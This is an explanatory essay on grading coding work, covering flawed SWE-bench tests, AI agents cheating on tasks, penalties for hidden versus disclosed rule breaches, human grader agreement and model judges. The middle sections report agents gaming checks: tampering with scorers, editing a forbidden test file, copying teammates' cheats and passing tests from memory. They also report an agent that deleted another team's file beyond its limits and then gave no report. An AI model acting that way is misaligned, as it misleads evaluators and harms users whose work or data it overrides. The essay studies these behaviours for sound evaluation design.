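When tests are hidden, an agent can fail for missing a detail it was never told about. In the original SWE-bench, the tests come from the change that fixed each bug, and the agent sees only the bug report. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a report that the machine learning library scikit-learn ignored a setting called `copy`. The developers decided to retire the setting, and the test requires a warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

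OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified its description was and on how likely its tests were to reject valid answers. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests. Including tasks with other faults, OpenAI removed 68.3%. It then chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench.

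OpenAI admits that the rule probably removed some sound tasks. If the three people judged the tests independently, each would need to flag only 27% of them for at least one person to flag 61%. So the 61.1% is better read as the share of tests that at least one careful developer doubted than as the share that were unfair.

Even this screening left many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for functions that the description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

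One narrow test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which doesn't appear in the task description, so a valid fix that doesn't define it crashes before any test can run. One wide test comes from a change that fixed three bugs, but the task describes only one of them, so an agent that fixes only that bug fails.

The 59.4% applies to a sample of tasks that were difficult for o3, where faults were likely to be common. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no honest answer could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score at most 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%. A one-point lead at that level might come from better programming or from better guesses about what the tests require.

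Models can also pass such tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software added that parameter. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions. An unstated requirement therefore favors a model that has seen the solution over one that only follows the instructions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its other audit also found many broken tasks.

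### Rules on how an agent works

Agents also break rules on tasks that they could complete honestly. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and one of the tracker's 17 benchmarks tests 20 models for cheating on ordinary tasks. The benchmark's cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a file of about 9 GB that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A test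 that measured only free space would have passed the agent.

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact place among the leaders is uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. The rates aren't comparable with ImpossibleBench's, where an agent can pass only by breaking a rule. They also don't measure the share of successful runs that involved cheating, which a grader would need to correct a pass rate. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

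Whether runs that break the rules count as passes or failures can greatly change the result. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts runs that break the rules as failures, which gives an estimate of about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that other ways of treating those runs raise the estimate to more than 270 hours, and that METR considers none of the figures reliable.

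Counting a rule-breaking run as a failure is right for measuring whether the user got acceptable work. It is a weaker measure of ability, because an agent that took a forbidden shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. If that isn't possible, a benchmark's results should include the score with these runs counted as failures, the score with them counted as passes, and the number of such runs.

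### What should earn credit

An agent given an impossible task can stop and say so, follow the written task and fail the test, or break a constraint openly. ImpossibleBench gives the same score to an agent that explains the fault in a test and one that uses up its submissions without mentioning it, though a person would much rather have the explanation.

A programmer who stops deserves full credit if the task is impossible and they identify the conflict. In the sorting task, a student who writes "O(n) is impossible here, because distinguishing n! orders takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons" has shown more understanding than one who submits merge sort without comment. A student who writes only "I couldn't do this" should earn nothing, because they could write that about any hard task.

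A benchmark that gives credit for stopping on impossible tasks should also include sound tasks, where stopping gets no credit. If stopping earned credit on every task, models would learn to give up, which is the usual objection to rewarding it. Suppose a model assigns probability r to a task being impossible and would solve it with probability q if it were possible. The expected score is r for stopping and (1 − r)·q for an honest attempt, so stopping scores higher only if r is greater than q / (1 + q). If q is 80%, r must be above about 44%.

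ImpossibleBench suggests that giving agents an explicit way to stop greatly reduces cheating by some models. When agents could end a run by flagging the task for a person, cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini describe the loss in performance on the original tasks as relatively small.

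Where the test is wrong, an answer that follows the written task should get full marks for correctness and compliance, even though it fails the test. Answer A is no worse because someone mistyped an expected value or picked `values` as a name. If the task gives the tests priority, the programmer should follow them. Some developers would argue that the tests are always the real specification, since code has to pass them to enter the project. But if the task doesn't set a priority, or puts the description first as ImpossibleBench's strictest prompt does, the grader shouldn't put the tests first afterwards. An answer can lose a point for not mentioning a test that the programmer could see was faulty, provided the task included an instruction to report such faults.

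When constraints conflict, the most useful response is often to break one openly. A developer who asked for comparison sorting in O(n) time probably wants a fast sort, and merge sort with a note about the limit gives them one. The grader can account for the conflict by dividing the number of constraints an answer satisfies by the most that any answer could satisfy. In the example with the sorted list, the unchanged input and the fixed memory, the most any answer could satisfy is two. Answer A, the heapsort and answer C would all get full compliance, and an answer that met only one requirement would get half.

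That division treats the constraints as interchangeable, but they may not be. If one of them protects somebody else's files, an agent shouldn't break it to satisfy a style rule, even openly, but should stop and ask.

A conflict between constraints and tests excuses only the breaches it makes unavoidable. An agent facing a faulty test can leave the test alone, fail it and report the problem, so it doesn't need to edit the file. Claude Sonnet 3.7's edit therefore broke the ban, though the breach was mild if the correction was right. The ban protects the user from agents that wrongly believe a test is faulty, so an agent's confidence that a test is faulty doesn't entitle it to ignore the ban.

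### Should disclosure reduce the penalty?

Disclosing a breach saves the grader from searching for it and lets the user repair the damage, but an agent may still score better by hiding it. If a grader notices a hidden breach with probability h and deducts P points for it, hiding loses h·P points on average, so disclosure scores better only if its deduction is smaller than that. ImpossibleBench gives an idea of h for automatic graders. When Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 read the records of agents that had cheated, they caught 86% to 89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. At a 42% detection rate, if the deduction for a hidden breach is 30 points, the deduction for a disclosed one must be less than 12.6 points for disclosure to score better.

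With a discount that large, as with any small deduction, some students would break the constraint on purpose and accept the loss. A model in training could likewise learn to break the constraint and confess.

It is better to keep the full deduction for an avoidable breach and add a separate one for hiding it. If P is the deduction for the breach, K is the extra deduction, and h is the chance that a hidden breach is caught, a student who confesses loses P points and one who hides the breach loses h·(P + K) on average. Confessing is the better choice if K is greater than P·(1 − h)/h. With a 30-point deduction and a 50% chance of detection, K would have to exceed 30, so a hidden breach would lose the student more than 60 points when caught. Before applying a penalty this harsh, a person should confirm both the breach and the concealment. Failing to mention a breach is weak evidence of hiding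 it, since many students break a constraint without noticing. A comment that claims O(n) time for a merge sort is much stronger evidence.

The programmer should lose no points for an unavoidable breach, even if they don't mention it, unless the task asked for a report. Disclosure should not change the compliance score in either case, because an answer that uses a banned set breaks the constraint even if the programmer admits it. Honest reporting can have its own rubric item.

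When many agents share their work, the disclosure should go to the grader rather than into the shared record. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's submission. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Publishing a list of penalized answers to discourage cheating could therefore lead other agents to copy them.

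### When to remove the task

A task belongs in a benchmark of ability only if at least one answer can satisfy everything in it. The simplest safeguard is to require a reference solution that passes the tests and meets every constraint. This catches impossible and contradictory tasks, but it often misses unstated details, because whoever wrote the reference solution usually knew them. To find those details, the task's author needs a second programmer to solve the task from the written description alone. If that programmer's answer is valid but fails a test, the test is wrong.

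If the fault is small, such as an input name the task doesn't specify, the author can add the missing detail to the task or loosen the test. Adding the detail changes the task, so the models must attempt it again. Loosening the test only requires rerunning it on the old answers. If neither repair is possible, the author should remove the task and recalculate every model's score without it. A broken task affects models' scores unequally, because models that remember the answer or ignore the constraints can still pass it.

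A low pass rate justifies inspecting a task but not removing it, because the task may simply be hard. Checking only the failures also introduces a bias. OpenAI's 2026 audit covered tasks that o3 often failed, so it was suited to finding tests that reject good answers but not tests that accept bad ones. Correcting only the first kind of error raises scores, so an audit should also include a random sample of the tasks that models pass.

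A teacher can't rerun an exam, so if a constraint turns out to be impossible, the fairest course is to drop the points for it, grade the rest as usual, and give extra credit to anyone who spotted the problem. This doesn't fully make up for the time students may have lost on it.

Deliberately impossible tasks are worth keeping, but in a separate set with a separate score, because the right response to them counts as a failure by the usual measure. As an alternative, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into terminal and coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. These tasks can remain solvable, which avoids the mismatch and lets the same run show both whether the agent finished the work and whether it followed the rules.

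## How far human graders agree

Answer B's mark depends on what its grader thinks of a banned set. Several teaching assistants usually share the grading in a large course, so two students who hand in the same program can get different marks. Researchers study this by having several people grade the same programs independently. How serious the disagreement looks depends a good deal on the statistic they choose.

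### Measuring agreement

Suppose two graders mark answers B and C out of 100.

| Answer | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 40 |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers to which both graders give the same mark. Here it is 0%, but it would be 100% if a difference of 20 points counted as agreement, so the figure means little without the tolerance. It also includes agreement that happens by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them.

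Rank correlation ignores the marks themselves and compares the order in which the graders put the answers. With n answers and no ties, Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between the two ranks an answer receives. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Both graders put B above C, so every d is 0 and ρ is 1.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the graders' disagreement with the disagreement to expect if someone shuffled all the marks among the answers:

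α = 1 − D_o / D_e

In the version for numerical marks, D_o is the average squared difference between two marks for the same answer. The graders differ by 20 points on both answers, so D_o is 400. D_e is the average squared difference between any two marks in the whole pool. The pool contains 80, 60, 60 and 40. The squared differences of its six pairs add up to 3,200, so D_e is about 533. Alpha is therefore 1 − 400/533, or 0.25.

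An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffling the scores would give. Alpha can also be negative, and would be −0.5 if grader 2 had given B 60 and C 80.

Agreement on the four marks in the table is 0%, 1 or 0.25, depending on the measure. Stemler (2004), in *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability*, calls it "at best imprecise" to treat agreement between graders as a single concept. Graders reach consensus when they give the same marks, and they are consistent when their marks follow the same pattern, even if one marks higher than the other. Our two graders are perfectly consistent but never give the same mark.

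Alpha also depends on which other answers are graded. If the graders also mark answer A, which both give 100, and an empty file, which both give 0, alpha rises to 0.94, although they still differ by 20 points on B and on C. Alpha can therefore be high in a study with many excellent and hopeless programs, even if the graders disagree about every program in between, which is where working code that breaks a constraint usually falls.

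### Twenty-eight graders with one rubric

In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2025) paid 28 students at King's College London, from third-year undergraduates to PhD students, to grade beginners' Java projects. The beginners had extended a simulation of foxes and rabbits with more species, a day and night cycle and some features of their own. The researchers divided the graders into seven groups of four, and each group graded its own set of 40 projects. Every grader gave letter grades from F to A++ using the course's original rubric, which has separate descriptions for correctness, code elegance, readability and documentation.

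The graders worked in two batches with a two-week gap. The researchers repeated one project from the first batch in the second without telling the graders. The last column of the table shows how far apart a grader's two grades for this project were on average, where A to A− is one step.

| Skill | Average alpha | Average AC2 | Average change on regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.220 | 0.629 | 1.79 steps |
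| Code elegance | 0.099 | 0.592 | 1.25 steps |
| Readability | 0.046 | 0.638 | 1.36 steps |
| Documentation | 0.055 | 0.596 | 1.57 steps |

Krippendorff recommends an alpha above 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. No group reached 0.667 on any skill. For correctness, the best group had an alpha of 0.45 and the worst had −0.07.

These alphas slightly understate how well the graders agreed. Only about 10% of the projects got less than a B−, so the disagreement expected by chance was small, and even modest differences lowered alpha a lot. Messer and colleagues also calculated Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to one grade being very common, and its averages are around 0.6. The alpha of 0.05 for documentation therefore doesn't mean that people graded at random. But the AC2 averages are also below the 0.667 threshold, and for projects in the middle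 of the scale, the four graders were typically at least three steps apart, such as from B+ to C+.

Of the 28 graders, 22 didn't notice that they had graded one project twice, and only one of those 22 gave it the same four grades both times. This is a strict test, since changing one grade by one step fails it, and one project is weak evidence about any particular grader. Correctness grades changed by almost two steps on average, which is more worrying. In interviews afterwards, 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently.

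### What the graders disagreed about

The group that agreed best on correctness was unanimous about only two of its 40 projects. One was the untouched starter code, and the other didn't compile and crashed if the grader repaired it.

The same four graders gave another project a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+. The program opened three windows, one of which did nothing visible, but it completed all the basic tasks and some of the optional ones. Two graders marked it down for the windows, and the other two mostly overlooked them. Some graders demand a nearly faultless program, while others reward what the student achieved. Messer and colleagues call this the hawk and dove effect, after a study of medical examiners.

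Graders on both sides could cite the rubric. Its description of an A requires all the basic tasks and some of the optional ones, and its description of a D includes a program that "functions incorrectly on some inputs/actions", so a program can fit both. Words such as "some" and "majority" also leave a lot to the grader's judgment, especially in the middle grades.

The rubric's correctness item also mixes whether the program works with whether the student followed the instructions, which is a problem for grading code like answer B. Every grade from B upwards requires that "all submission instructions were followed correctly", while a C allows violations of "minor details". A grader who reads the rubric literally can't give a B or higher to a flawless program that breaks one instruction, but a grader who takes correctness to mean that the program works would give it an A. Readers can't tell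 from the grade alone which interpretation the grader used.

Some of the disagreement had causes other than judgment. One project's correctness grades ranged from F to A+ because the researchers had accidentally added extra files when they anonymized it. They told the graders to delete these files, but the two who gave an F for code that didn't compile had probably not done so. Most of the graders had never graded before, but those with up to a year of experience agreed no better than the beginners. Too few had more than a year of experience to show whether it improves agreement.

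The results come from one open-ended assignment at one university, and the graders knew their grades would not affect any student's record. A task with two precise constraints should be easier to grade consistently. But the university had used the rubric for years, so graders in other courses with general descriptions of each grade probably also have trouble grading consistently.

### Same order, different points

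An older study, *What are we thinking when we grade programs?* (2013), seems to contradict all this. Four experienced instructors graded a programming problem, two using detailed point schemes and two judging each program as a whole. Their scales differed, but their raw scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81. According to the paper, this suggests that people with teaching experience mostly pick out the same programs as excellent or terrible.

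For *A Closer Look at the Differences Between Graders*, Albluwi (2018) asked instructors and teaching assistants to score pieces of code that resembled students' exam answers. Some graders considered certain solutions "very good" that others considered "very bad". Graders at the same institution could differ widely even on very simple programs. Albluwi suggests four causes: different views on how much syntax matters, the lack of an objective measure of how serious a logic error is, different ways of building rubrics, and subjective judgment. Some graders also gave marks that didn't match what they thought the solution was worth.

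Both findings can be true, because a correlation of 0.81 across the whole set of programs leaves room for sharp disagreement about a few. Suppose one grader ranks the four answers to the duplicate task A, C, B, D and another ranks them A, C, D, B. Two answers differ by one place each, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. These graders have nearly the same correlation as the four instructors, yet they disagree about whether working code that breaks a ban is better than compliant code with a bug.

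Graders can put answers in almost the same order as experts and still give them different points. *SimGrade*, by Johnson-Yu, Bowman and colleagues, uses data from 199 graders on four exams in an introductory Python course. The grading software gave everyone grading a question some answers that senior teaching assistants had already marked. The graders' marks followed these expert marks closely, with an R² of 0.947, which means that a straight line accounts for about 95% of the variation. But the typical error (the root mean square) was 7.5 percentage points per question, which the researchers describe as nearly a full letter grade.

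The R² is high because the answers varied so much in quality. If the errors were unrelated to how good an answer was, the two figures imply that the expert marks had a standard deviation of about 32 points. A set of working programs with different breaches would have a spread closer to 10 points, and the same errors would then give an R² of only about 0.64, even though each student's mark would still be 7.5 points from the right one.

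Graders can also agree on the points themselves. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), three people graded exam answers about the Linux command line, with an intraclass correlation of 0.949. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from real differences between the answers, and the version used here also falls if one grader is harsher than the others. In *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), two instructors separately marked 26 questions for each of five students, with a kappa of 0.77. Exam questions with narrow answers leave graders much less room to disagree than a simulation of the student's own design, which probably explains most of the gap between these results and Messer and colleagues'.

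### Right results by the wrong method

No published study seems to have had several people grade working code that broke a constraint stated in the task, and the closest evidence comes from physics.

Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2004), in *Grading student problem solutions*, interviewed 30 physics lecturers in Minnesota and had them score answers to an exam problem from 0 to 10. One answer gave detailed reasoning but reached the right number through two mistakes that canceled out. Another reached the right number with a few equations and no explanation. Twelve lecturers scored the detailed answer higher, 13 scored the unexplained one higher, and five scored them equally.

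Henderson and colleagues analyzed six of the interviews closely. These lecturers wanted to see reasoning, but most were also reluctant to take points off an answer that might be right, and most tended to assume that the student had thought correctly. The researchers attribute the different scores to where each lecturer placed the burden of proof. One wanted evidence that the student understood and gave the bare answer a 4. The other five wanted evidence of a mistake before deducting much, and gave it between 7 and 10.

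Three of those five teachers required students to show their reasoning, which is close to a stated constraint. They scored the bare answer 7, 9 and 9.2 out of 10. So even teachers who had the same rule and agreed that a student had broken it deducted anywhere from 0.8 to 3 points.

The comparison with the duplicate task is limited. The bare answer didn't show its method, so the lecturers had to guess whether the student had reasoned properly, whereas anyone who reads B can see the set. The burden of proof would matter more for a rule such as not looking at the tests, because breaking it leaves no trace in the code. The detailed answer isn't much like D either, because its final number was right. A program has to work on many inputs, and two mistakes that cancel out on one will often show up on another. The study is good evidence that teachers differ widely in how they weigh method against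 result, but it doesn't show how many points they would take off B.

In *Assessment of code, which aspects do teachers consider*, Neutens, Coolsaet and wyffels (2022) had 13 Flemish secondary school teachers grade visual programs by five fictional pupils. The study is relevant here, though it deals less directly with stated constraints. One pupil made a robot drive in a square by copying the same blocks instead of using a loop. He also made it stop before a wall by timing the drive instead of reading the distance sensor.

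All 13 teachers considered whether the programs worked, and for most of them this largely determined the score. Two teachers instead first checked whether the pupil had correctly used the constructs the exercise was meant to practice, such as loops and sensors, and looked at the result last. However, the assignments never told pupils to use a loop or a sensor, so the copied blocks broke no stated rule. Teachers might well have been stricter if the assignments had required these constructs.

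Teachers sometimes overrule their own tests' results. In *A Block-Based Testing Framework for Scratch* (2024), teachers wrote tests for pupils' programs and then made a final assessment of each function. They overrode the tests in 150 cases, and the researchers considered 77 of these changes wrong. In 45 of the 77, the function had passed and the teacher apparently decided to be stricter. The researchers would have preferred the teachers to add their extra expectations to the tests, where another grader could see them.

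### Whether the code broke a rule, and what that costs

Two graders can give B different marks because they disagree about whether it broke the ban or about the penalty. There is much more evidence on the first disagreement, and it is fairly reassuring. In *MCJudgeBench* (2026), three people labeled whether texts met constraints such as avoiding the letter "e", with "partial" as a third option. Their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) was 0.88. Gunnu and colleagues' two annotators had an agreement of 0.86 on a related task, rating whether constraints were relevant, objective and limited to one requirement each.

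Graders agreed less when the instruction was about changing existing code. For *CodeChat-Eval* (2026), two of the researchers checked 100 automatic verdicts on whether a model's revision had followed an instruction, and their kappa was 0.64. They first had to decide whether the instruction applied to the code at all, so they could disagree about that too.

People agree much less when they judge generated code in general. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.26 between people who assessed short pieces of generated code, and 0.60 for program repairs. The tasks, people and scales all differ, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of asking a narrower question, but they fit the idea that people answer "does this code use a set?" more consistently than "how good is this code?"

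Graders may still disagree about the size of the penalty, because many courses leave it to them. York University's *Marking Scheme of Lab Test 1* (2009) requires code to follow the specification, for example by using recursion, to get the full mark for each test it passes, but gives no figure for the reduction. Two teaching assistants using this rule, or the range of 1 to 100 points in East Carolina University's *Notes on Grading of Programming Assignments*, could agree that B breaks the ban and still mark it 85 and 40. Albluwi's remark about logic errors applies here too, since there is no objective measure of how serious a breach is. The course has to choose a number, and graders will be more consistent if it does so before they start.

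### What improves agreement

An analytic rubric, which scores each aspect of the work separately, helps graders agree somewhat more. Messer and colleagues cite a review of 75 studies in which rubrics made grading more reliable if they were analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by examples or training. They also cite a later experiment with English and mathematics teachers in which analytic grading was only slightly better than overall judgments. Their own rubric already separated four skills, so splitting the grade is not enough when each description is vague.

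Training can show graders that they disagree. Georgia Tech's *Research Explores Fair Grading in Large CS Classes* describes a workshop in which 50 teaching assistants graded two incorrect solutions, first at their own discretion and then with a rubric that gave points to each component. A live graph showed them the spread of marks after each round. The organizers report that the rubric significantly reduced the inconsistencies, though they give no figures. The graders marked the same two solutions in both rounds, and nobody tested whether they stayed consistent on new ones.

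A workshop for the duplicate task could use B and C in the same way. If one assistant takes off 15 points for the set and another takes off 60, they can resolve the difference before it affects any student.

*Improving the Reliability of Grading Written-Response Coding Questions* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate procedure used in a large introductory course. Each grader marked one question for every student, and two graders marked each question. Differences of more than 20% went to adjudication. The researchers then calculated intraclass correlations and found poor agreement on two questions. After they clarified the rubric and had those questions regraded, the correlations ranged from 0.892 to 0.967.

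Without the answers that scored zero, agreement ranged from 0.831 to 0.875. The range is lower because it leaves out answers, such as an empty file, that everyone agrees earn nothing. It better shows how graders treat programs with some merit, and the agreement is still good. The improvement could be due to the clearer rubric, the second reading, or both.

Having one person grade a question for the whole class applies the same standard to everyone, though that standard may not be right. A harsh grader who takes 60 points off B takes 60 off every B. The grader can still drift, as Messer and colleagues' repeated project shows, so a long pile still needs some checks. The software in Johnson-Yu and colleagues' data checks graders by inserting answers that an expert has already marked.

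Double grading takes twice the time and catches only differences larger than the chosen threshold. The two graders at the start of this section differ by exactly 20 points on each answer, so neither difference would exceed a 20% threshold. Totals can also hide disagreements. If one grader takes 20 points off for the set and the other ignores it but takes 20 off for poor names, their totals match and nobody reviews the answer. For code with stated constraints, it is better to compare the graders' verdicts on each rubric item and resolve any disagreement about whether the answer complied.

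The order in which graders see answers may also affect their accuracy. Johnson-Yu and colleagues found that graders made smaller errors when one of the previous three answers resembled the current one. In a simulation based on this trend, assigning similar answers to the same grader and showing them in a suitable order cut the average error from 10.2% to 2.7%. The simulation assumes that the similarity itself makes graders more accurate, but nobody has yet tested this by reordering answers for real graders.

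A course could try this with little effort on the duplicate task. The syntax-tree check can collect most of the answers that use a set or dictionary, and one person can grade them in a row. That person's severity would then affect all of those students and only them, which is another reason to set the deduction before grading.

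## What developers prefer and where model judges differ

A developer who gets answers from two models can keep the one they like without grading either. Websites and editor extensions have recorded many thousands of these choices, and researchers use them to test scoring formulas and model judges. Developers usually don't give reasons for their choices, so researchers have to infer how much compliance with the task's constraints affected them.

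### Votes on coding answers

LMArena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Its coding section has more than 800,000 votes. The site turns them into a rating for each model on the Elo scale, which chess also uses:

chance that X beats Y = 1 / (1 + 10^((Y's rating − X's rating) / 400))

A model with a lead of 100 points should therefore win about 64% of its votes against the other.

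Zhong and colleagues compared the ratings of September 18, 2025 with two results from SWE-IF: the share of the original problems that a model solved, and the share of answers that complied when the prompt contained one added instruction. They combined the two as

composite = α · compliance + (1 − α) · pass@1

and looked for the α that best matched the ratings. They did this with both Spearman's rank correlation and Pearson's correlation, which uses the numbers themselves instead of their order:

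r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is a model's composite score, y is its rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. If the points lie on a rising straight line, r is 1.

Pearson's and Spearman's correlations can differ a lot. Suppose four models have composite scores of 50, 60, 61 and 62 and ratings of 1300, 1420, 1410 and 1400. Pearson's correlation is 0.96, because the weakest model is far behind on both measures. Spearman's is only 0.2, because the two measures rank the other three models in opposite orders.

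On the BigCodeBench tasks, which resemble everyday programming, the best weight on compliance was 40% by Pearson's correlation and 70% by Spearman's. The best weights on contest problems were similar. On the everyday tasks, compliance alone predicted the order of the models better than correctness alone, with a Spearman correlation more than 0.1 higher. On contest problems, correctness alone was clearly the better predictor, probably because people who enter a contest problem mostly want a program that solves it.

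The table shows the BigCodeBench results for the seven leading models in the study.

| Model | Pass@1 | Compliance, one instruction | LMArena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 51.1% | 88.8% | 1481 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.4% | 82.2% | 1470 |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 82.9% | 1467 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.8% | 84.9% | 1460 |
| Kimi K2 | 47.2% | 85.0% | 1454 |
| o4 mini | 52.3% | 84.8% | 1428 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.4% | 81.7% | 1419 |

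Among these seven models, Spearman's correlation with the rating is 0.39 for compliance and −0.04 for correctness. That fits the paper's view that compliance is what separates the advanced models, but seven models are too few to rule out chance. Claude 4 Sonnet and o4 mini score almost the same on both measures, yet their ratings differ by 32 points, so voters must also have cared about something else.

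### What the best weights mean

The best α depends on how widely each measure varies, so the 40% isn't the share of a developer's preference that depends on compliance. On contest problems, compliance ranged from 53% to 82%, while pass rates ranged at least from 22% to 85%. Even with equal weights, correctness would separate the models more. The 40% also doesn't support setting w at 0.4 when grading single answers, although the numbers happen to match.

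Zhong and colleagues chose α after seeing the ratings, and their options included 0 and 1, which use one measure alone, so some mixture was almost bound to do best. The evidence for a mixture is that it did best by what they call a clear margin, but they didn't test the chosen weights on other models.

The number of models is also small. One of the 31 had no rating, which leaves 30 for BigCodeBench and 23 for the contest problems. Pearson's correlation between compliance on contest problems and the ratings, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.60, but with 23 models the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.25 to 0.81. A difference of 0.1 between two correlations could easily be due to chance.

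The larger problem is that these data compare models rather than individual answers. The voters wrote their own prompts, which may not have included SWE-IF's instructions or any other constraints. A model that follows instructions about docstrings may also explain its code well and understand vague requests, and voters may be rewarding those abilities. So the correlation can't show that a voter who asked for code without sets would prefer A to B.

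Presentation also affects the votes. By default, LMArena adjusts its ratings for features such as length and formatting. Claude 4 Opus leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 11 points with this adjustment and trails by 38 without it. In both cases, a mixture of compliance and correctness matched the ratings best.

### Model judges and developers' choices

Researchers can also test a model judge on individual pairs of answers. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 judges in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, using a method they call TRACE. Seven of the judges were general-purpose models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Four were trained specifically as judges, and two were reward models, which give each answer a numerical score.

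The developers' choices came from three settings, with about 500 from each. In code completion, a code editor showed two ways to fill a gap in a file and the developer picked one. In code editing, the developer highlighted some code, described a change and chose between two versions. The third setting was chat, with examples from LMArena.

Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. On the pairs where a judge made the same choice both times, the best judges agreed with the developer 56% to 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

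| Setting | Best judge | Matched the developer | Kept its choice when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 82% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 57% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 (70B) | 67.4% | 36% |

The last column follows from the paper's overall accuracy figures, which evidently count a changed choice as an error. It makes the best chat judge look much worse. If a coin toss decided the pairs where Atla Selene 1's choice changed with the order of the answers, the judge would match the developer only about 56% of the time. GPT-5 mini matched the developer on 65.6% of the pairs where it was consistent, but it was consistent on 88% of all pairs, so the same method would give it about 64%. Anyone using a judge to compare answers should run it in both orders and report how often the result changes.

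People can't predict another developer's choice perfectly either. Mittal and colleagues had annotators judge 30 examples from each setting, and the majority agreed with the original developer on 83.3% of the completions, 66.7% of the edits and 70.0% of the chat answers.

With 30 examples, 83.3% means 25 agreements, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 93%. The interval is about 49% to 81% for edits and about 52% to 83% for chat, so the annotators may have done barely better than chance on the edits. The sample is too small to measure how far the judges fall short of people, but it shows that part of the disagreement comes from differences in taste, which no judge could predict from the code.

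### Which criteria the judges weigh differently

To explain the disagreements, Mittal and colleagues compiled criteria that might affect a developer's or a judge's choice. GPT-4o generated criteria from a sample of the pairs, and three engineers explained their choices on 30 examples per setting. A model merged the results into ten criteria for each setting, such as clarity, brevity and error handling. GPT-5.1 then compared the two answers in every pair on each criterion.

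The next step was logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options:

log(odds of choosing X over Y) = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

Here s₁ is 1 if X is better on the first criterion, −1 if Y is better, and 0 if they are equal. The method finds the weights β that best fit the choices. If developers tend to pick the clearer answer when the answers are equal on the other criteria, clarity gets a large weight. The researchers fitted the formula separately to the developers' choices and to each judge's, then compared the weights.

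In code completion, for example, GPT-5 mini's weight on clarity was 0.58 lower than the developers'. Since e^−0.58 is about 0.56, greater clarity multiplied a suggestion's odds with this judge by a factor only 56% as large as with developers.

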